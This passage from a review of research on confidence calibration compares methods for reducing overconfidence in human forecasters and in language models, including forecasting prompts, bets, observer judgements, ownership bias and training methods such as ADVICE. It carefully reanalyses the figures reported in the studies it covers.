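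Across question sets and prompts, Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness tended to be higher where the Brier score of the agreement figures was *worse*. This held in all 16 models and was significant in nine. Fact-and-Reflection, which had improved calibration in GPT-3, cut faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29 in the four models they tried it on. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time, but the study evaluated the prompts only for faithfulness and accuracy, not for whether the models hedged mainly on wrong answers.

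### Missing details and doubtful actions

For an agent that carries out tasks, the missing information is often something the user left out. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between two sources of uncertainty. The task may be hard, in which case the agent should proceed carefully, or a request such as "find me a shirt" may be incomplete, in which case it should ask.

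His prompt therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the goal has only one correct interpretation, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next action will help. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) on shopping and household tasks. He had made half of the tasks incomplete by deleting details.

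He scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of clarification requests that were justified with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked for clarification. The table averages results across the five models and adds a comparison that the paper lacks, an agent that always asks for clarification.

| | One confidence figure | One figure, kept in memory | Two figures | Always asking |
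|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks: F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Household tasks: correct decisions | 58% | 63% | 68% | 50% |
| Shopping tasks: F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Shopping tasks: correct decisions | 32% | 29% | 49% | 50% |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly works better than using a single number. On household tasks, the agents could tell complete requests from incomplete ones better than chance. On shopping tasks, their decisions about whether to ask were no better than chance on average, although GLM-4.7 got 72% right.

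Adding a request uncertainty score did not make action confidence better at predicting failure. On the unmodified shopping tasks, the final action confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 with the one-number prompt and 0.83 with the two-number prompt. Request uncertainty predicted failure less well. Matsnev's formula scores it as though high uncertainty predicted success. With that direction reversed, its value at the first step has an average AUROC of 0.62 on the same tasks. This is unsurprising, since an agent can fail at a clear request.

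Some of the highest AUROC figures in the paper reflect the number of steps in each attempt, not the model's confidence. On household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's confidence over all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Matsnev then replaced the confidence figures with random numbers and got 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts take more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product.

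Calibration remained poor. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every prompt on every set of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The extra questions may also have distracted the agents slightly, since the average success rate across all models and tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with two figures.

The study does not quite test Walters's question. All three prompts tell the agent to explain what information might be missing, so no comparison isolates the effect of asking. The prompts also put this explanation after the confidence figure, whereas Walters's participants listed their unknowns before deciding how sure they were.

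## Base rates, warnings, bets and incentives

A forecaster estimating how likely a government is to fall within a year can study that government in detail, or she can first ask how often similar governments fall in a year. That frequency is a base rate, and the group of similar governments is a reference class. Starting from a base rate should reduce overconfidence, because a vivid story about one case can make a rare outcome look almost certain.

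Warnings and bets give people nothing new to think about. They can help only if people are able to judge their own confidence better when they have a reason to try.

### Forty-five minutes of training

The best evidence on base rates in people comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed.

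The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training that took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for traps such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are halved here to make them roughly comparable with those for models.

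| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: no training | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1: scenario training | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| Year 1: probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2: no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2: probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |

Probability training improved the score by 0.01 to 0.02 at every stage, a worthwhile gain for 45 minutes of training. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 10% and 12% in the tournament's first two years and by 6% and 7% in its last two.

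Training improved calibration in both years, though only just significantly, and improved resolution more clearly (p < 0.001 both times), so it did more than make people cautious. Moore, Swift and Minster (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, also found that training reduced overconfidence. Unlike someone taking a quiz, a forecaster gives a probability that is both her answer and her confidence, so better resolution may mean that she has learned more about the events, not that she has become better at noticing her own mistakes.

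It is also uncertain how much of the benefit came from base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes tended to score better. This correlation may exist because good comparison classes are easier to find for predictable events. In the first year, probability training beat scenario training overall (p = 0.026), but among people who answered more than 30 questions, the two improved scores by almost the same amount (10% and 11%).

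### Certain enough to bet

The tournament forecasters were worst calibrated when they were certain. When they gave a probability of 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed the early errors to a failure to update.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had found much the same in 1977 with general-knowledge questions. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a 1993 textbook by Scott Plous, people who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right 70% to 85% of the time. To check that people had not misunderstood percentages, the researchers ran another experiment that asked for odds instead, using pairs of causes of death such as leukemia and drowning. Across the formats, people were wrong about a fifth of the time when they were certain,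 yet they were willing to risk money on those answers.

The bets suggest that people meant what they said. If someone exaggerates because nothing is at stake, a bet should make her report her real opinion, but if she sincerely believes a wrong answer, she will just lose money. Payment had the same limit in Moore and Healy's experiment, where students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes even though honest reporting paid best.

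Warnings seem even less likely to help someone who is sincerely wrong. In experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston, telling people to be fair and unbiased worked less well than asking them to consider the opposite. The tournament's probability training included a warning about overconfidence, but no group received the warning alone, so its effect is unknown.

### Imaginary bets and small real ones

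Decision analysts, who help organisations put numbers on uncertain quantities, often use imaginary bets to test whether an expert believes her own estimates. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, tried this on 110 undergraduates in Turin. The students estimated quantities such as the area of Italy and the expected rise in sea level over the next century. For each quantity, they gave a lowest and a highest value they were absolutely sure about, then filled in the distribution between them.

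Some students then considered a bet that would pay €1 if the truth was above their lowest value but cost them €100 if it was below. Anybody who is sure of their lowest value should accept, so students who refused had to lower it. They did the same for the highest value. The other students had to say whether they could think of an explanation, called a counterfactual, for the truth being outside their range, and to widen the range if they could.

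Neither procedure helped much. Students revised about a third of their ranges, and did so significantly more often after counterfactuals than after bets. But ranges that should have had a 90% chance of containing the truth still missed it about half the time, even with the most extreme misses excluded as outliers. Counterfactuals led to slightly fewer misses than bets, but the difference was not significant.

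The experiment also compared two ways of filling in the distribution. In the fixed-probability method, students named a value for each given probability, such as a best guess with a 50% chance of being too low. In the fixed-value method, they gave probabilities for set points in their range. The fixed-value method produced slightly fewer misses, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

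Bets were more useful for correcting the middle of the distribution. The researchers asked students whether they would rather bet on the truth being above or below their median, and those with a preference had to move their median. With fixed probabilities, 59% of these students' answers moved towards the truth and 32% moved away from it. With fixed values, about as many moved away as towards.

The researchers also explained a scoring rule to the students and promised €100 to whoever scored best. This was a poor incentive because a prize for first place alone can reward risky estimates. A student who reports her honest uncertainty may do well on average without ever winning.

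In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared small real-money bets with two other techniques. They asked 241 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to say how confident they were. One group first explained why the opposite answer might be right. Another received 200 coins, worth $1 in total, and could bet up to ten on each answer. A third practised on 20 extra profiles with feedback, and a control group did none of these.

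All three techniques raised accuracy. Thinking of the opposite and getting feedback also lowered ECE compared with the control group, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may not have been motivating enough, which seems plausible because the largest possible loss on an answer was five cents.

The bet was also badly suited to improving calibration. It paid even money, so anyone who thought she was more than 50% likely to be right would expect to earn most by betting all ten coins, whether she was 55% or 95% confident. The confidence figure she reported afterwards had no effect on her earnings, whereas a proper scoring rule would have rewarded her for reporting the right figure.

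The lower ECE in the other two groups does not prove error detection either, because accuracy also rose, which can lower ECE by itself. The proportions of overconfident and underconfident answers did not differ significantly between groups. People in the control group rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and think-the-opposite groups did, even though the control group had the worst calibration.

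### Thirty-eight prompts

Tetlock and Mellers, who belonged to one of the five research teams in the tournament, later tried many of the same ideas on language models. Their paper with Schoenegger and Jones, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), compared a plain request for a probability with 37 alternatives, most of which added or changed a few sentences. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and concerned events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models saw only the question, without any news.

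The table shows how nine of the alternative prompts changed the Brier score. Negative figures are improvements, and asterisks mark significant changes. The table also gives the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which would fall if a prompt made the models hedge.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency reasoning: say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 |
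| Base rate first: start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Premortem: imagine that the event has happened, then that it has not | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Sources of uncertainty: list missing data, possible flaws in reasoning and unexpected events | −0.005 | 14.2 |
| Overconfidence warning | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Scoring rule: a Brier score will measure accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 |
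| Tipping: earn up to $100 | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian reasoning: start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030* | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select: write five candidate answers and pick the best | +0.033* | 17.5 |

Only two of the 37 prompts differed reliably from the plain request, and both made the forecasts worse.

The result for base rates is closer to significance than the paper suggests, however. The frequency prompt had a z-ratio of −2.56, which corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01. The paper lists 0.128 as the unadjusted value and 0.774 as the adjusted value, but 0.128 is what 0.01 becomes after one correction for testing 37 prompts, so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. The result is non-significant after one correction, so their conclusion stands, but the evidence for a benefit is not as weak as a p-value of 0.774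 implies.

A simpler preregistered analysis did favour the two base-rate prompts, even after correction. It also favoured a prompt that asked for a general principle to guide the forecast. But it treated the four models' answers to the same question as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

The estimated gains of 0.011 and 0.014 are about the same size as the gain from training people. The tournament could detect a change that small because it had hundreds of forecasters in each group. With 100 questions, the uncertainty around each estimate for the models was about 0.011 either way, before allowing for the number of prompts. Any benefit for these models was therefore too small for the experiment to detect with confidence, which doesn't show that base rates help people but not models.

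The gain, if real, may come from lower forecasts overall rather than better discrimination. The two base-rate prompts produced the lowest average forecasts of all 38 prompts, just under 43%, compared with 45.3% for the plain request. If well over half of the events did not happen, lowering every forecast by two or three points would improve the Brier score without separating likely events from unlikely ones any better.

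### Was there any overconfidence to remove?

Warning the models to "be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties" had almost no effect. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 without it, so the models did not generally hedge by moving their forecasts closer to 50%.

But these models had very little overconfidence to begin with. Being close to 50% does not prove this, since a forecaster who always says 60% is overconfident if she is right half the time. A rough check is possible from the published averages. If a forecast of p is calibrated, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). The average of that quantity over all the forecasts is therefore the score they would earn if they were calibrated:

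score if calibrated = m(1 − m) − s²

where m is the average forecast and s is the standard deviation. For the plain request, m was 0.453 and s was 0.185, which gives 0.214. If the actual score is much higher than this, the forecasts are overconfident. The table compares the two for some of the prompts, with actual scores estimated from the paper's averages and differences.

| Prompt | Score if calibrated | Estimated actual score | Difference |
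|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.214 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| Frequency reasoning | 0.204 | 0.202 | −0.002 |
| Overconfidence warning | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.001 |
| Tipping | 0.203 | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.187 | 0.246 | 0.059 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

With 100 questions, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. On these estimates, the best uniform correction to the plain forecasts would have been to move each one about a tenth of the way towards 50%, which would have improved the Brier score by less than 0.001. Even a warning that produced exactly this correction would therefore have looked useless in this experiment.

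The choice of questions helps explain the lack of overconfidence. Some were about whether a daily temperature in France or an American interest rate would be higher a week later. A model with no current data can hardly do better than a forecast of about 50%, and forecasts on questions based on economic, financial and weather data were closer to 50% than those on questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Wikipedia. A fairer test of warnings would use tasks on which models are badly overconfident, such as the patch reviews studied by Kaddour and colleagues.

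### How careful reasoning made forecasts worse

The Bayesian prompt pushed forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt and made them overconfident. They scored about 0.246, barely better than forecasting 50% for every question. If they had been calibrated, they would have scored 0.187, much better than the plain forecasts.

Pulling the Bayesian forecasts nearly halfway back to 50% would have been the best uniform correction, but it would have recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Overconfidence therefore explains about half of the loss, and the rest came from the forecasts becoming less informative. The same rough calculation gives a similar split for the prompt that asked for five candidate answers.

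Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The comparison with the base-rate prompt is consistent with this explanation. Both prompts start from historical frequencies, but the Bayesian one also asks for a new probability after each piece of information. The models had no new evidence, so they had to supply these pieces from memory. If several pieces rested on the same fact, updating on each one separately would move the forecast too far.

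The failure of the prompt with five candidate answers is harder to explain. A similar technique, naming rival answers, often reduced overconfidence on factual questions. But there the models gave probabilities to several answers, whereas this prompt had them choose the most promising one and discard the rest. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to propose and evaluate competing forecasts in a single reply.

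### Incentives in a prompt

The tipping prompt offered the model $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, with the tip falling by $2 for each percentage point closer to 50%, where it reached zero. Taken literally, this pays for extreme forecasts whether or not they are right. Forecasts moved from 13.4 to 16.0 points away from 50%, and the Brier score got slightly worse, though not significantly. Because the incentive was a bad one, the result gives no reason to think that a well-designed reward would fail.

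The scoring-rule prompt came closer to a useful incentive, because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. But the prompt contained only an explanation of the score and a statement that it would be used to measure accuracy, with no instruction to minimise it and no reward for doing so. Prompts that stressed how much the forecast mattered to the user's career or personal life also changed the score by only 0.004, for the worse.

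A prompt can describe a payment, but the model never receives it, so the described incentive works at most as an instruction. (Rewards during training are different, because they change the model itself.) A clear instruction would state the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

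p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%. A prompt like this asks the model to use its confidence, not to lower it. Raising the penalty should then make the model withhold more answers. If its confidence is informative, the answers it withholds should mostly be wrong. If it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, the penalty has only made it quieter.

### Combined prompts and newer models

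A single instruction may be too weak to match a whole training course, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. They combined instructions that had looked promising, borrowed prompts from earlier forecasting papers, and had OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools write others. They also added two reasoning models from 2024, o1 and o1-mini.

None of the longer prompts reliably improved the forecasts. The best, which combined all the promising ideas from research on people, lowered the Brier score by 0.009, and base rates combined with frequency reasoning lowered it by 0.004. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the base-rate prompt removed its apparent benefit. These results are evidence against a large effect, particularly because the researchers reused the same 100 questions. Any prompt that had scored well on them by chance in the first study had a good chance of scoring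 well again.

The closest match to tournament training was a long prompt that told the model to act as a superforecaster, Mellers and colleagues' name for their best performers. It explained calibration and resolution, recommended starting from reference classes, and warned against overconfidence and underconfidence. The prompt changed the score by −0.002, but the uncertainty was again about 0.011 either way, so a benefit at the lower end of the human range remains possible.

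One prompt made the forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023, although experienced human forecasters had written it. The model had to state odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then combine everything into a final forecast. Like the Bayesian prompt, this prompt required several explicit revisions without any new evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues report largely the same results for the reasoning models as for the others.

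Improvements in the models have mattered more than these prompts. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and asked them 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.188 for GPT-4o. That gap is almost four times the largest improvement from any prompt in the 2025 experiment on ForecastBench questions. Lu also found that asking for a range before the final probability worked slightly better than asking directly for a number and a confidence level.

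A bad prompt can still make newer models forecast worse. Lu had the same models write a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discussed what had happened. The prompt told the models that these forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters regretted a mistaken prediction. Brier scores worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 for o3 and from 0.181 to 0.235 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but improved slightly for Qwen3-235B, from 0.192 to 0.187. Telling a model that a forecaster is never wrong is nearly the opposite of warning it about overconfidence, and may well have made the models too certain. But the story format changed at the same time, and Brier scores alone cannot distinguish overconfidence from a loss of useful information.

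## Judging an answer separately from producing it

People who have settled on an answer may start defending it. One remedy, used by Koriat and colleagues, is to ask them for reasons against the answer, but this may be unreliable. Allwood and Johansson (2004), in *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments*, cite two later studies that failed to reproduce the benefit.

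Another remedy is to have somebody else judge the answer. Many organisations review decisions this way, assuming that someone who did not make a decision can assess it more impartially. If that is right, people should be more overconfident about their own answers than about identical answers given by a stranger.

### Other people's answers

Derek Koehler found the opposite in 1994. Some of his participants answered open-ended questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture, and others judged those answers. The people who gave the answers were less confident in them than the people who judged them. On general-knowledge questions, the first group was also less overconfident, better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

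Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, repeated the comparison on three tasks. Participants identified countries from their outlines and a few statistics, dated historical events, or played psychiatrists who adjusted drug doses to bring a simulated patient's mood into a target range. Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997), in *Judgments of Decision Effectiveness*, used the same psychiatric task, with an observer playing a nurse who sat beside each psychiatrist. The table lists the figure for people judging their own answers or decisions first, then the figure for observers. Asterisks mark significant differences.

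| Task | Success rate | Confidence | Calibration term (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32% | 38%, 50%* | 0.051, 0.109* | 0.124, 0.089* |
| Historical dates | 23% | 43%, 47% | 0.087, 0.125* | 0.026, 0.022 |
| Treatment (Koehler and Harvey) | 27% | 60%, 53%* | 0.158, 0.146 | 0.031, 0.034 |
| Treatment (Harvey and colleagues) | 37% | 62%, 52%* | 0.133, 0.080* | 0.055, 0.056 |

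Observers were more cautious only in the treatment task. Their resolution there was no better than the psychiatrists', so observing lowered confidence without improving error detection. In the countries task, observing made both calibration and resolution worse.

Koehler's explanation is that people who have to come up with an answer usually think of several and still have the rejected ones in mind when they state their confidence, while an observer sees only the chosen answer. Two of his results support this. When everyone chose from a fixed list of options, people became more confident in their own choices than observers were. And when an unrelated task separated answering from rating, people's confidence in their own answers rose to about the observers' level, presumably because they had forgotten the alternatives. Koehler and Harvey did not reproduce the effect of the delay, possibly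 because their participants spent it answering more questions about countries.

People choose the option they have the most evidence for, and an observer who knows slightly different things will on average have less evidence for that option. This could explain the observers' caution in the treatment task, again without assuming that people favor an answer because it is their own.

Asking observers to name an alternative before rating the original answer had no significant effect in any of Koehler and Harvey's three experiments. In the dating task, the alternatives were closer to the truth than the original guesses (off by 126 years on average, against 155), but only about half as far from the original guesses as independent guesses would have been. An observer who doesn't notice that the original guess influenced her own may take their similarity as confirmation. Koehler and Harvey warn that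 in such cases considering alternatives may do as much harm as good.

These comparisons also confound whose answer is being judged with whether it was recalled or recognised. Allwood and Johansson removed the second difference by giving everyone two-option questions, and they let observers switch to the other option. In their first experiment, with 104 students, average confidence was 70.5% for people's own answers and 72.7% for other people's. But overconfidence was higher for their own answers (4.7 points against 2.4), because observers, who could switch, were right more often. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs of students, confidence was again lower for people's own answers, and overconfidence did not differ significantly. Resolution was slightly better for their own answers in both experiments, though the difference in the second just missed significance.

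Ownership therefore seems to lower people's confidence on most knowledge questions and to raise it when they are trying to control an outcome. Observers were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in any of these experiments. But an observer is also a different person with different knowledge, so this kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership. A cleaner experiment would show people their own earlier answers disguised as a stranger's, which is hard to do convincingly.

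### The same answer under another name

A chat model receives a conversation as text divided into the user's turns and its own, so a researcher can easily disguise who wrote an answer by putting it in either speaker's turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

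On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average increase was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. The paper's headline figure of 26% comes from the verbal scale, where the increase ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3-30B. The effect was smaller on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also became more confident on MMLU, by 8 to 22 points.

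Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the term "ownership bias" for models' tendency to be more confident in their own answers than in a user's. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, should have had the opposite effect. Coding agents have shown a less consistent preference for their own patches.

On MMLU, however, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, and asked for its confidence in each, so at least three of the four "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore shows how a model rates an answer attributed to it, rather than one it has worked out. The prompts also differed in wording, as one asked how confident the model was in "your answer" and the other in "the answer". Some of the effect may come from this difference.

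The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared in the model's own turn, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's turn. These totals fit Wang and Stengel-Eskin's view that models accept claims too readily, and models seem even more likely to accept a claim they appear to have made themselves.

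### Better judgement, or just lower numbers?

To remedy this, a program can present the model's answer in a new conversation, as though the user had supplied it, and ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no training or access to the model's internals.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the remedy by ECE and the Brier score, not by AUROC, so they did not measure discrimination directly. Their figures still allow a rough test. If every confidence figure falls by the same amount d, the Brier score improves by

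2dm − d²

where m is the average overconfidence beforehand. Since m cannot be larger than the ECE, the ECE gives an upper limit on how much blanket hedging of this kind could achieve. When Qwen3-30B gave percentages, for instance, its confidence was 0.354 lower for the user's answers, and its original ECE was 0.676. An equal cut to every figure could have improved its Brier score by at most 0.353. The actual improvement was 0.354.

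The table applies the same calculation to each model and averages the results. Arrows run from the model's own turn to the user's turn.

| MMLU, average of six models | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.501 → 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.297 → 0.208 | 0.547 → 0.352 | 0.433 → 0.181 |
| Improvement in Brier score | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.252 |
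| Most that an equal cut could explain | 0.085 | 0.191 | 0.189 |

For P(True) and percentages, lowering confidence equally on every option could account for nearly all of the average improvement. Giving every option 25% would have scored 0.1875, which is better than either method scored even after the remedy. So for percentages, the usual way of asking for stated confidence, the gain seems to come mostly from lowering confidence across the board.

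The verbal scale did better. At least a quarter of its improvement must have come from something other than lowering confidence equally across options, and the two Qwen3 models reached Brier scores of about 0.06, which requires separating right options from wrong ones very well. A plot of the individual ratings also suggests good separation. It shows a cluster of wrong options that the models gave almost no confidence when the user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same options were presented as the models' own.

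Even this does not show that the model can detect errors in its own answers, which is what a user needs. Most of the MMLU ratings were of options the model would never have picked, and rejecting those is much easier than recognising that its top choice is wrong. A direct test would use only answers the model actually gave and compare AUROC under the two presentations.

### Estimating before answering

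A more drastic way to keep a model's answer from biasing its confidence estimate is to ask for the estimate before the model answers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* calls this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE). The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. It answers them in a separate conversation.

The 2025 paper tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions. Its fairest comparison is with a "quiz" prompt, which has the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. Both methods ask for a total, so they differ mainly in whether the model answers the questions before estimating. The table gives ECE averaged separately over the three expert-level subjects and over high-school and college biology, the easiest questions in the study.

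| Model | Expert questions: quiz → AFCE | Easy biology: quiz → AFCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.39 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.16 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

AFCE greatly improved every model's calibration on hard questions but worsened Llama's and Claude's on easy ones. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, so it could be overconfident by at most 10 points, yet its ECE there was 0.171. Much of that error must be underconfidence. For these two models, AFCE seems to have replaced a high default estimate with a lower one. GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely under AFCE than under the other prompts, which lowering every estimate by the same amount could not have achieved.

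People also become less confident when asked to estimate their total score, even after answering. Allwood and Johansson's students gave their own answers an average confidence of 70.5%, but then estimated that they had got 60% right, when the true figure was 66%. The quiz prompt did not have this effect on Claude, whose ECE on expert questions was about 0.5 whether it rated each answer or estimated a total.

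AFCE as tested does not show which answers to check, because an estimate of six correct out of ten applies equally to all ten. Asking about one question at a time would solve this. The coding agents that estimated their chances before starting work did roughly that, and their estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those of agents that had seen the finished patch.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

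Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) give a seemingly opposite diagnosis in *ADVICE*, arguing that models are overconfident because they attend too little to the answer when they state their confidence.

To test this, the researchers gave Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities each model assigned to every possible confidence rating. For many pairs of answers, the two sets of probabilities were almost identical. This would be reasonable if the models had given all the answers equally low confidence, but their ratings were high. The researchers also replaced the answer with meaningless filler, and the models whose results they show remained highly confident.

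*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, tracing inflated stated confidence to a small group of components inside the model that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration.

Seo and colleagues tried to fix the fault through training. They collected 1,000 to 2,000 TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly, and paired the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. The training widened the gap between the two answers' confidence ratings, with the correct answer rated higher. The table gives AUROC before and after training.

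| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA (logic problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 | 0.521 → 0.593 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.578 |

This is error detection, and it also transferred, though more weakly, to two question sets the models had not trained on. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points in the two models for which the paper reports it. Only prompting the models to consider their own answer raised AUROC by at most 0.035, so they seem to need training.

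The claim that ignoring the answer is the *primary* cause of overconfidence is harder to accept. ConfTuner, which trains confidence directly on a version of the Brier score, produced a higher AUROC than ADVICE with Mistral and Gemma on all three sets of questions. Models can evidently learn to spot their errors without training that contrasts right and wrong answers, and other methods may work better.

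### Do the two findings conflict?

AFCE works by having the model estimate its confidence without an answer, and ADVICE works by making it take its answer into account. The findings behind them are compatible because AFCE varies whether the model has answered at all, while Seo and colleagues' comparison varies only the answer's content. Answering could easily make a model more confident even if that content has little effect. The filler test fits this account well, since confidence stayed high when filler replaced the answer.

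The two methods also estimate different probabilities. AFCE's is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and ADVICE's is the probability that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model nearly always gives Canberra as the capital of Australia but, because of randomness in sampling, writes Sydney this time. An answer-free estimate would still be about 95%. Only an estimate that takes the answer into account can catch the error. But if the model knows nothing about the mayor of a small town, the question alone should be enough to produce a low estimate, and a plausible name can only make that estimate less accurate.

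Ownership bias may connect the two. Seo and colleagues presented the answers as the model's own output, which inflates confidence in wrong options. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the options to the user's turn, Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested, improved its Brier score on the verbal scale from 0.371 to 0.155. That is better than giving every option 25%, so the model's confidence must have depended partly on what the options said. Its confidence may therefore seem unaffected by an answer's content partly because the answer is presented as its own. Repeating the ADVICE comparison with the answers in the user's turn would show how much this presentation matters.

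## Second answers, averages and debate

People who answer the same question twice often give different answers. The average of the two may be closer to the truth than a single answer, and the gap between them is a sign of how unsure the person is. Psychologists have mostly studied the averages, while AI researchers have mostly used disagreement among a model's answers to measure its confidence.

### Why two guesses can beat one

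Suppose the true value is 100 and someone guesses 110, then later 80. Her errors are 10 and 20, but the average of her guesses, 95, is off by only 5 because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If her second guess had been 120, the average would have been 115, which is further off than her first guess. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) shows that when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true value, their average beats the first guess as long as the second error is less than three times the first.

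In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy in both cases, but more after the delay, presumably because people were less influenced by their first guess.

Herzog and Hertwig looked for a way to get this benefit without the wait. They had 101 students in Basel date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then had to assume that each estimate was "off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give another date. The others simply guessed again.

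| Second estimate | On the other side of the truth | Error reduced by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same student, told to assume an error | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another student | 17.6% | 7.1% |

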